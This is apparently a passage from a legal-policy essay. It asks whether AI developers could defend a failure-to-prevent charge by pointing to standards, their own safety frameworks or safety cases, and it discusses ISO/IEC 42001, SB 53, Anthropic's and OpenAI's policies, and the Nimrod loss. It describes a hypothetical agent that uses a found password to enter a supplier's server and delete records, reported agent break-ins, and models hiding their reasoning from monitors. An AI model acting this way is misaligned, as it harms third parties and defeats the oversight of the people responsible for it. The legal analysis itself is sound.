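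By early December 2026, one standard had reached that stage. EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable for the purposes of the Act on 14 October. Providers that implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026)).

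Article 17 covers quality management, including written procedures for design, testing and incident reporting. The presumption does not extend to the Act's separate requirements for risk management or for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could therefore benefit from the presumption for its procedures even if an authority proved that the system itself was not robust enough.

Standards on the other subjects are still at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members as a draft for comment in May. To save time, the two bodies had decided in October 2025 that they could skip the formal vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft had a positive outcome, and deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They called the measure exceptional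 and temporary. The European Ombudsman has since asked for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another postponement if the standards are still unfinished (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

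Compliance with even a complete set of standards would not settle a failure-to-prevent trial. The presumption of conformity concerns duties under the AI Act, and a criminal court would have to apply it to the new offence only if a legislature extended it. The standards are also written for high-risk uses, whereas most of frontier developers' work falls under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have their own code of practice.

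### Texas, Colorado and the NIST framework

In the United States, a few state legislatures have named specific frameworks in their laws. Texas did so in an AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and had not been amended as of August. Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in certain ways. One way is an internal review, provided that the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the NIST framework, or with another recognised AI risk management framework. The statute does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could argue that the standard qualifies as another recognised framework.

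Under the Texas statute, substantial compliance with the Profile is a defence only if the company's own internal review uncovered the violation. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, treats compliance as a defence by itself. A company that discovers a violation through red-teaming or an outside complaint can use the defence without following any framework. Read literally, the defence does not require the company to correct what it found, although a separate section prevents the state from suing a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of being notified.

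The same section creates a "rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care", whether or not the company follows a framework. This reverses the burden that Slabe would place on AI developers. The presumption may have little effect in practice, since most of the law's prohibitions on companies depend on intent, and no section expressly imposes a duty of reasonable care. Texas also allows no civil penalties over an AI system that nobody has deployed, so the law would be a poor model for an offence meant to cover internal testing.

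Colorado's 2024 AI Act had gone further. It required companies using AI for decisions about matters such as jobs or loans to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful bias in those decisions. Companies could demonstrate this care with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework (Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)) or, according to the trade publication LawFuel, with ISO/IEC 42001. The Act also contained a defence for companies that followed a recognised framework and had both discovered and cured a violation, a stricter condition than the one in Texas.

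Colorado replaced the Act before its start date of 30 June 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, repeals and re-enacts the whole part of the state code that contained the Act. It drops the duty of care, the required risk management programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The governor signed it on 14 May, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

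In 2018, Ohio gave frameworks a more direct effect in data breach cases. A business sued there for failing to protect personal information has a defence if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. This defence is easier to justify than an equivalent one for AI would be, because experts wrote the cybersecurity frameworks with data breaches in mind. It also applies to civil claims for compensation, and a legislature might be more reluctant to let companies avoid criminal liability in the same way.

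### A certified developer whose model does something unexpected

Suppose a developer holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its research as well as its products. During an internal evaluation, the developer tells an AI agent to make a slow piece of software run faster. The agent finds a password in an old log file, uses it to log in to a supplier's server and deletes thousands of customer records to free up space. The harm exceeds the threshold for the offence. No clause of the standard mentions agents, passwords or other companies' servers.

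The developer would argue that it had adopted the leading international standard, that outside auditors had approved its management system and that nobody could have listed every strange thing an agent might do. The prosecution would reply that clause 6 requires the developer to identify its own risks, so it should have assessed this one even though the standard doesn't mention it. After the July 2026 break-ins, a developer could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable that an agent would attack outside systems. The prosecution would also ask whether the developer had marked any relevant Annex A controls as inapplicable, and why.

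The result should depend on what the developer had done. It would have a reasonable chance of proving the defence if it had assessed the risk of agents reaching outside systems, removed passwords from the test environment, blocked outside connections and monitored the agent, but the agent got through because of an unknown flaw in a supplier's software. It should lose if its risk assessment had covered only biased and inaccurate answers and it had left the agent connected to the internet. It could hold the same certificate in both cases, so the certificate would not help the court tell a careful developer from a careless one.

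The work behind the certificate would be more useful, because the standard obliges a developer to keep dated risk assessments, test results and records of corrections, the kind of evidence Skansen lacked. Some of those records might hurt the developer, for example if an internal audit had warned about stray passwords and nobody had removed them. Having no such process would be worse, given how strictly the Home Office treats a missing risk assessment. It therefore makes sense to treat the standard as a minimum, so that failing its basic requirements counts heavily against a developer but meeting them proves only part of the defence.

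### Risks that the standards leave out

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to test for any particular dangerous capability. Its Annex C gives examples of objectives and sources of risk, but they are broad, such as safety, security and a lack of transparency. Unless its own risk assessment led it to do so, a developer would not have to test whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

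The 2024 edition of the Generative AI Profile is more specific, listing 12 risks that include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lower barriers to cyberattacks. The 12 are mostly risks of people misusing a model or relying on it too much. The list has no separate entry for a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, evades monitoring or behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

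Neither document sets a capability threshold at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, or a minimum standard for isolating a model during testing. These omissions matter most for frontier developers, whose models are the most likely to cause the kind of harm Slabe has in mind. The more detailed commitments on dangerous capabilities are in safety frameworks that those companies write themselves and can change.

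## Could a developer be judged by its own published safety framework?

In a safety framework, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, says how it will test for them, and sets out the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that had proposed the idea. A court could use a framework more easily against a developer than in its favour, because breaking one's own safety rules is good evidence of carelessness, while keeping them proves little if the rules were weak.

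### From a threshold to a safeguard

The frameworks of the best-known developers require certain protections once a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR reviewed, sets them for misuse, automated machine learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

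Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, covering help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned systems in sensitive settings, and the automation of research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance document.

All three companies have a threshold for models that would help people with modest skills or resources to build a chemical or biological weapon, but they word it differently.

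| Company | What the model would have to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI (High) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

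Anthropic has already had to apply this threshold. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. As a precaution, it activated ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections for the relevant models in May 2025, although it was unsure whether they had crossed the threshold.

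Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers scan users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from these filters, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and guards the model's weights against theft. It then has to judge whether these measures are enough, and the test it recommends is whether there is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that test continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

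If a developer cannot put the safeguards in place, it has to decide whether to stop. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy had both, but the company rewrote its conditions two months later.

### The duty to follow the text

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required large frontier developers, which it defines by computing power and revenue, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides what the framework says on each of these subjects.

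If a developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies to a materially false or misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A break-in that cost its victim $5 million would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, but could well exceed the harm threshold of a failure-to-prevent offence. A developer could therefore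 have a complete framework under SB 53 that gave little attention to the harm it was on trial for. SB 53's duties also add to those in other laws rather than replace them, so complying with it would not by itself defeat a criminal charge.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. The governor signed the Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum civil penalties to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for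 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Nolan (2026) reported in February, weeks after SB 53 took effect, that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The parties disagreed partly because the rules were arguably unclear, and the group thought OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

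### What a prosecutor could do with a framework

To answer a procedures defence, a prosecutor would want to show that the developer foresaw the danger and that a practicable precaution existed. The developer's own publications often contain evidence of both. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. If Astra had later attacked an outside company, OpenAI could hardly have called the attack unforeseeable. It would also have struggled to argue that safeguards during development were unreasonable, since it had chosen to require them at the Critical level. A careful drafter would settle in advance whether that requirement applies when a company merely cannot rule out that level.

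It is fair to judge a company by a standard it chose. Developers know their models better than any court does, and several wrote their frameworks before the law required them to. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it supported holding companies publicly accountable for their framework commitments, with monetary penalties. A developer that ignored its own policy would resemble the companies in the SFO's bribery cases, whose staff sidestepped the rules while managers failed to enforce them.

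Some departures from a framework should count for little. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and then extended the interval to six months. If somebody had stolen the model's weights that week, the late evaluations would have been almost irrelevant to the theft. A court should ask whether the developer made the broken rule to prevent the kind of harm that happened, and whether following it would probably have made a difference.

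A developer's compliance with its own framework should carry less weight than a serious breach of it. A developer that followed its framework exactly would have proved that it was consistent but, like the packaging firms in the Home Office's example, would still need to show that its rules dealt properly with the harm in question.

### Vague promises and movable ones

Much of the language in frameworks is too vague for a court to tell whether a developer has complied. OpenAI does not say how small a risk must be before it is "sufficiently" minimised. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this vagueness, arguing that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own recommendations, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk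 assessment.

This objection is weaker in a failure-to-prevent trial because the developer has the burden of proof. If nobody can tell what "sufficiently" meant when the company released the model, the company may be unable to prove that it took enough care. A developer would therefore be sensible to write down its interpretation before each release. Precise rules also have drawbacks. Anthropic used to specify lists of controls for future models but stopped because it found this overly rigid. METR notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily than most developers on numerical test scores. A court could check these easily, but a test that suits this year's models may be of little use for next year's.

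Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months. OpenAI once said that it would release no model above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after a revision in April 2025, OpenAI would release high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A court could apply the version in force when the harm happened and treat earlier versions as evidence of what the company once thought necessary and feasible.

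Some companies keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and says that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires. Both companies explain the division openly, and it may make their legal duties clearer. But a developer might then break its more demanding policy without breaching the document it published under SB 53. A criminal court need not respect the division, because the procedures defence depends on the precautions the company took, whichever document described them.

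Judging each developer only by its own framework would also reward those that promise little. Suppose one company promises to test every model for hacking ability and skips a test, while a competitor promises no tests and runs none. If the two models cause the same harm, it would be perverse to convict only the company that made the promise. A court can avoid this by using the first company's framework as evidence against the competitor, because it shows that a similar business thought such testing useful and affordable.

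### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a test of these objections, because the company weakened an important promise and explained why. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and completed a further assessment. More generally, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did.

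Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost or one that signals a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the first, it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it will delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It has no commitment to stop if careless rivals are pressing ahead, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It recommends more demanding safeguards for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone.

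Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Competition.** If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.
- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and in the United States the emphasis had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
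- **Feasibility.** Some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The revision also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to obtain a public review of it from outside experts.

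Suppose Anthropic later released a model without safeguards that the 2025 text would have required, and somebody used the model to cause a disaster. If the court applied only the new text, Anthropic would have lowered its own legal standard by editing a document. If the court applied the old text, developers would learn not to make ambitious promises in case they later proved unworkable. It would be fairer for the court to examine why Anthropic changed the text.

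Ambiguous test results would not help Anthropic much, since it had already applied its ASL-3 safeguards while in doubt. The feasibility argument is stronger, because no court should demand security that experts think impossible, but a company can always decline to train or release the model. The argument about competitors would be the hardest to use. A jury deciding what was reasonable in all the circumstances might accept that one company's pause could have increased the danger overall, but Anthropic would have to prove it, and any evidence about what its rivals would have done would be speculative.

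### Common practice and the tugboat case

An old American case deals with the simpler excuse that everyone else did the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), coal barges sank in a storm while tugs were towing them along the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still found the tugs' owners at fault. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the court relied on the cost of a radio relative to the value of the lost cargo. They conclude that the test in American negligence law is reasonable practice, so voluntary standards can already carry weight. The case concerned civil liability and would not bind a criminal court, but its reasoning suits a defence that depends on reasonable precautions.

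The case matters because developers' frameworks resemble one another, so a developer might point to METR's comparison of them and argue that it had followed industry practice. But the resemblance comes partly from imitation. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the policies are adequate than if each company had reached the same conclusions independently.

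The frameworks also shared omissions. METR's list of the risks that each framework covered in 2025 includes misalignment or loss of control by name only for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. A developer whose agent attacked outsiders during a test could have replied that most of the industry's published rules did not address the danger. Under *T.J. Hooper* that would be no excuse if the missing precaution was cheap and obviously useful, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet. That reply is also harder to make now, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control, Anthropic has its threshold for misaligned systems, and California requires developers to address models that circumvent oversight.

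The precedent is much less useful for judging expensive precautions. A radio was cheap and plainly worked, whereas a company that halted development of a model could lose its market, and specialists may disagree about whether halting would have prevented the harm.

Falling below common practice would hurt a developer's defence more than matching it would help. Legislators in California and New York have found that major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, so a large developer without one would begin its defence at a disadvantage. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and a prosecutor might ask why they were missing.

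METR's comparison records whether each document contains elements such as a threshold or a halting condition, and quotes the relevant passages. It does not score how demanding a commitment is or measure whether the company has kept it. Anthropic still has conditions for delaying development, for example, so a count of these elements could show no change after February 2026 even though the promise is much narrower. Anthropic says it will commission a review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, but the reviewer will check procedures, not results. To decide whether the safeguards were good enough, a court would have to examine the developer's argument for them, and Anthropic now prefers to ask developers for such an argument instead of a fixed list of controls.

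## Can a safety case show that reasonable precautions were taken?

A developer that has kept to its own framework still has to explain why the framework was good enough. Companies in other dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A good safety case would help a court more than a certificate or a framework, because its author has to argue that the precautions were enough. But companies can write safety cases to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, 14 people died after a fire on a Royal Air Force aircraft whose safety case had missed that risk.

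### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a reactor can run at full power without an unacceptable risk to the public. The author divides this into sub-claims that would together make it true, such as that the cooling system will keep working during a power cut. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results or design calculations, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. The whole argument applies only to a particular operating context, so a safety case for a ferry on a sheltered river would not cover the same ferry at sea.

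Much of the work on safety cases for AI starts from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Buhl and colleagues insist that the argument must be about outcomes, so it isn't enough for a developer to argue that it followed a standard or used the best available tests. The developer may rely on its safety framework, for instance by showing that a model is below every capability threshold, but it then has to justify the thresholds. Buhl and colleagues also assume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. Slabe's offence would place the burden of proof the same way.

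Regulators in energy and transport used to check mainly whether a product followed detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow the rules without thinking through what might go wrong. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A nuclear operator must now maintain a safety case from construction to decommissioning, and the regulator examines it before allowing major steps such as starting a reactor. Offshore oil companies had to adopt safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. They cannot run a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case, and they commit an offence if they then ignore the safety procedures in it. Civil aviation relies more on design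 rules for aircraft, and British regulators expect safety cases mostly from airports and air traffic services. The Ministry of Defence requires them for military aircraft.

In these industries, an expert regulator reads the safety case before any harm occurs. Under a failure-to-prevent offence alone, nobody outside the company would have to read it until after the harm, and the first outsiders to read it might be prosecutors.

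### A worked example on cyber misuse

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding security holes. It cannot use the simplest safety case for AI, an "inability argument" that the model is not capable of causing serious harm, so it has to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. Its top claim is that, for the next six months, customers' use of the model will not create an unacceptable risk of a cyberattack causing more than $10 million of damage. The operating context is one version of the model, which customers can use only through the company's servers, with its filters switched on.

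| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Developer's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filters block almost all requests for serious help with an attack | Outside testers spent 400 hours trying to get past them and succeeded twice, and the company fixed both holes | Criminals have more time and may find other ways | 95% |
| 2. Staff cut off any attacker who gets through before serious damage occurs | The company hid 50 mock attacks in ordinary traffic, and its monitors caught 46 | Real attackers may behave differently from the mock ones | 80% |
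| 3. Nobody can run a copy of the model without the filters and monitors | A security firm tried to steal the model's weights and failed | A foreign state's hackers may be better than the firm | 90% |

All the figures are invented, but the measures resemble real ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's training and testing by checking the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The system added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. A court could use such a figure to decide whether a similar precaution would have been too expensive for another developer.

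The second sub-claim is the weakest part of the example. Company staff wrote the mock attacks, so the test covered only tricks they had thought of. An attacker might divide the work among dozens of accounts so that each request looked like the work of a legitimate security tester. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning could also be misled. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report by Axios, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. If that is right, a good detection rate in a test could overstate how well the monitor works on the model itself.

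### How the doubts add up

The argument needs all three sub-claims because the filters let a few attackers through, the staff could not handle many more, and neither safeguard would apply to a stolen copy. If the three doubts are unrelated, the chance that every sub-claim is true is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68 per cent. If they are related, the chance could be as low as 65 per cent, when no two sub-claims can be false together, or as high as 80 per cent, when the first and third can be false only if the second is. The developer therefore cannot be more confident in the top claim than in its weakest sub-claim.

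This calculation also indicates where extra work would be most useful. If the developer improved its filters until it was 99 per cent confident in the first sub-claim, its overall confidence would rise only to 71 per cent. Raising its confidence in the second from 80 to 95 per cent would bring the total to 81 per cent. Overall confidence tends to be lower in longer arguments. With 14 unrelated sub-claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is slightly below one half.

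A better design can reduce the number of things that must go right. Suppose the developer hired enough staff to deal with every attacker even if the filters failed completely. Either safeguard would then be enough, and the chance of both failing would be 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent. Overall confidence would rise to 89 per cent, and nearly all the remaining doubt would come from theft. But this assumes that the two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. If the filters and the monitors used the same AI model to recognise attacks, one trick might defeat both, and the chance of both failing could be as high as 5 per cent.

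A jury shouldn't accept 68 per cent confidence in a safety argument just because it is more than half. The balance of probabilities applies to whether the developer took reasonable precautions, and it might be very unreasonable to release a powerful model with about a one in three chance that the safety argument was wrong. The percentages are also judgements, so a developer could choose flattering ones.

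Showing that a risk is very small is even harder. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They offer this threshold only as an illustration, and do not claim that the sketch would be sufficient. If there were even a 1 per cent chance that the argument contained a serious mistake, the developer could not claim that the risk was below the threshold unless it also had good reason to think that the model would be very unlikely to cause such an event despite the mistake.

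### What it would add at a trial

The first advantage of a safety case written before release is that the developer cannot have shaped it to fit the harm, whereas an explanation prepared for trial will naturally emphasise whichever safeguards worked. A safety case would give the court the developer's reasons as well as the kind of dated record that Skansen lacked.

A safety case commits the developer to the reasons written in it. If the developer wrote that its monitors would catch an attacker within half an hour, but nobody watched the alerts at weekends, the prosecutor would not have to prove what a reasonable company would have done about weekends. The developer could still offer a different explanation in court, but the jury could compare it with the safety case.

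A complete safety case also names the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains after all precautions and that the company has decided to accept. Someone at the company has to sign for that decision. In the example, the developer accepted the risk that attackers might spread their work among many accounts. An expert witness could ask why it had not looked for accounts that shared payment details, what such a check would have cost and whether anybody had suggested it. These questions are much easier to argue about than whether the company's safety culture was generally good.

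The same openness could hurt an honest developer, because a prosecutor would quote the accepted risk as if it were an admission of guilt. The judge should explain to the jury that every product leaves some risk. Otherwise, developers would learn to omit the risks they accepted, which are the most useful part of a safety case.

The case's value as evidence also depends on its operating context. If the harm happened in the eighth month, or after the developer had connected the model to new tools, a case that covered only six months of use without those tools would not help. Buhl and colleagues set a similar limit in their sketch, where the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and must write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance.

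### The Nimrod safety case

The usual warning about safety cases is the loss of Nimrod XV230, an RAF surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire and exploded soon after refuelling in mid-air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on an exposed part of a duct, although a leaking fuel coupling remained a realistic possibility (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

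BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He found that, if it had been prepared with proper skill and care, it would have identified the fire risks from the duct and the refuelling equipment, and the loss would have been avoided.

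Haddon-Cave traced the failure mainly to the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated the work as paperwork. The ministry's project team put a fairly junior person in charge of the job and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. In November 2004, when the safety case was still unfinished, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning. Bruxelles2 (2009) reported that he held about ten people responsible, half from the ministry and half from BAE Systems and QinetiQ, so having an independent adviser had not been enough.

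Haddon-Cave then looked at the ministry's other safety cases and found 12 common faults. Some were faults of writing, such as excessive length and obscure language. Others were more serious:

- The authors wrote to give the answer that people wanted, that the aircraft was safe.
- They buried the major hazards among minor ones.
- The ministry routinely paid consultants who might never have seen the aircraft.
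- Auditors checked how people had produced the document instead of whether it was right.
- Nobody updated the document afterwards.

All of these could happen at an AI company. Staff might hire consultants who have never used a new model, or assume it is safe because the last four caused no trouble. That assumption would be even less justified than it was for the Nimrod, because the Nimrod's 30 years of service were with the same kind of aircraft, while an AI developer replaces its models every few months.

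The government responded by keeping safety cases. In his December statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He had recommended that they be short, easy to understand and produced mainly by people who know the equipment, who would revise them as experience accumulates. The ministry also set up an independent regulator for military aviation.

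### Arguments about safety cases for AI

One reason for caution is that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also mention the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because it is very difficult to write or review an adequate one. They still recommend that AI developers start writing and sharing them, partly because developers have to open their assumptions to criticism, and partly because the method can keep up with models that change quickly. They concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable systems, which limits even a well-written safety case.

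The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates. One is a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. Another is a sketch of a "control" argument, in which the developer tries to show that monitoring and restrictions would prevent harm even if the model attempted it. The control argument is more relevant to the strongest current models, because a developer that cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities, as OpenAI could not for Astra in August 2026, cannot honestly argue that its model lacks them.

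Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think that this research uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They object most to the timing, because engineers develop a safety case alongside the system and maintain it until decommissioning, whereas much of the AI research concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful choices throughout development, not because it passed a test at the end. A typical AI safety case, they argue, relies on the developer having found no problem with the finished model. They note that Buhl and colleagues and some of the Institute's researchers do discuss the earlier stages, but only briefly.

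This criticism matters for an offence that covers internal use. A developer could write an excellent safety case for releasing a model to the public and have none for the months when its staff were training and testing it. If an agent escaped during those months, the release case would be almost useless as a defence. The jury would also want to know about earlier choices, such as whether the developer rewarded the model in training for getting round obstacles.

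Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of the Institute's cyber template. In one place, the template lists evidence under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A cross-examiner would look for this gap. A model might fail 100 hacking tests because it cannot hack, or because the testers gave it poor tools. Without the argument, a jury cannot tell which explanation the developer had considered.

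Feakins and colleagues discuss a different objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but Greenblatt's worry also applies to ordinary practice. Anyone whose job is to finish an argument that a model is safe has a reason to stop looking for evidence of risk once the argument seems complete, as happened with the Nimrod.

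One possible remedy is for someone else to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are unconvinced, because the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea, and because its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither reason shows that using both would fail for AI. In a trial, the prosecution would in effect present the risk case, and the developer would be better prepared if it had already heard one.

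### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, it wrote, this documentation would "rise to the level" of a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

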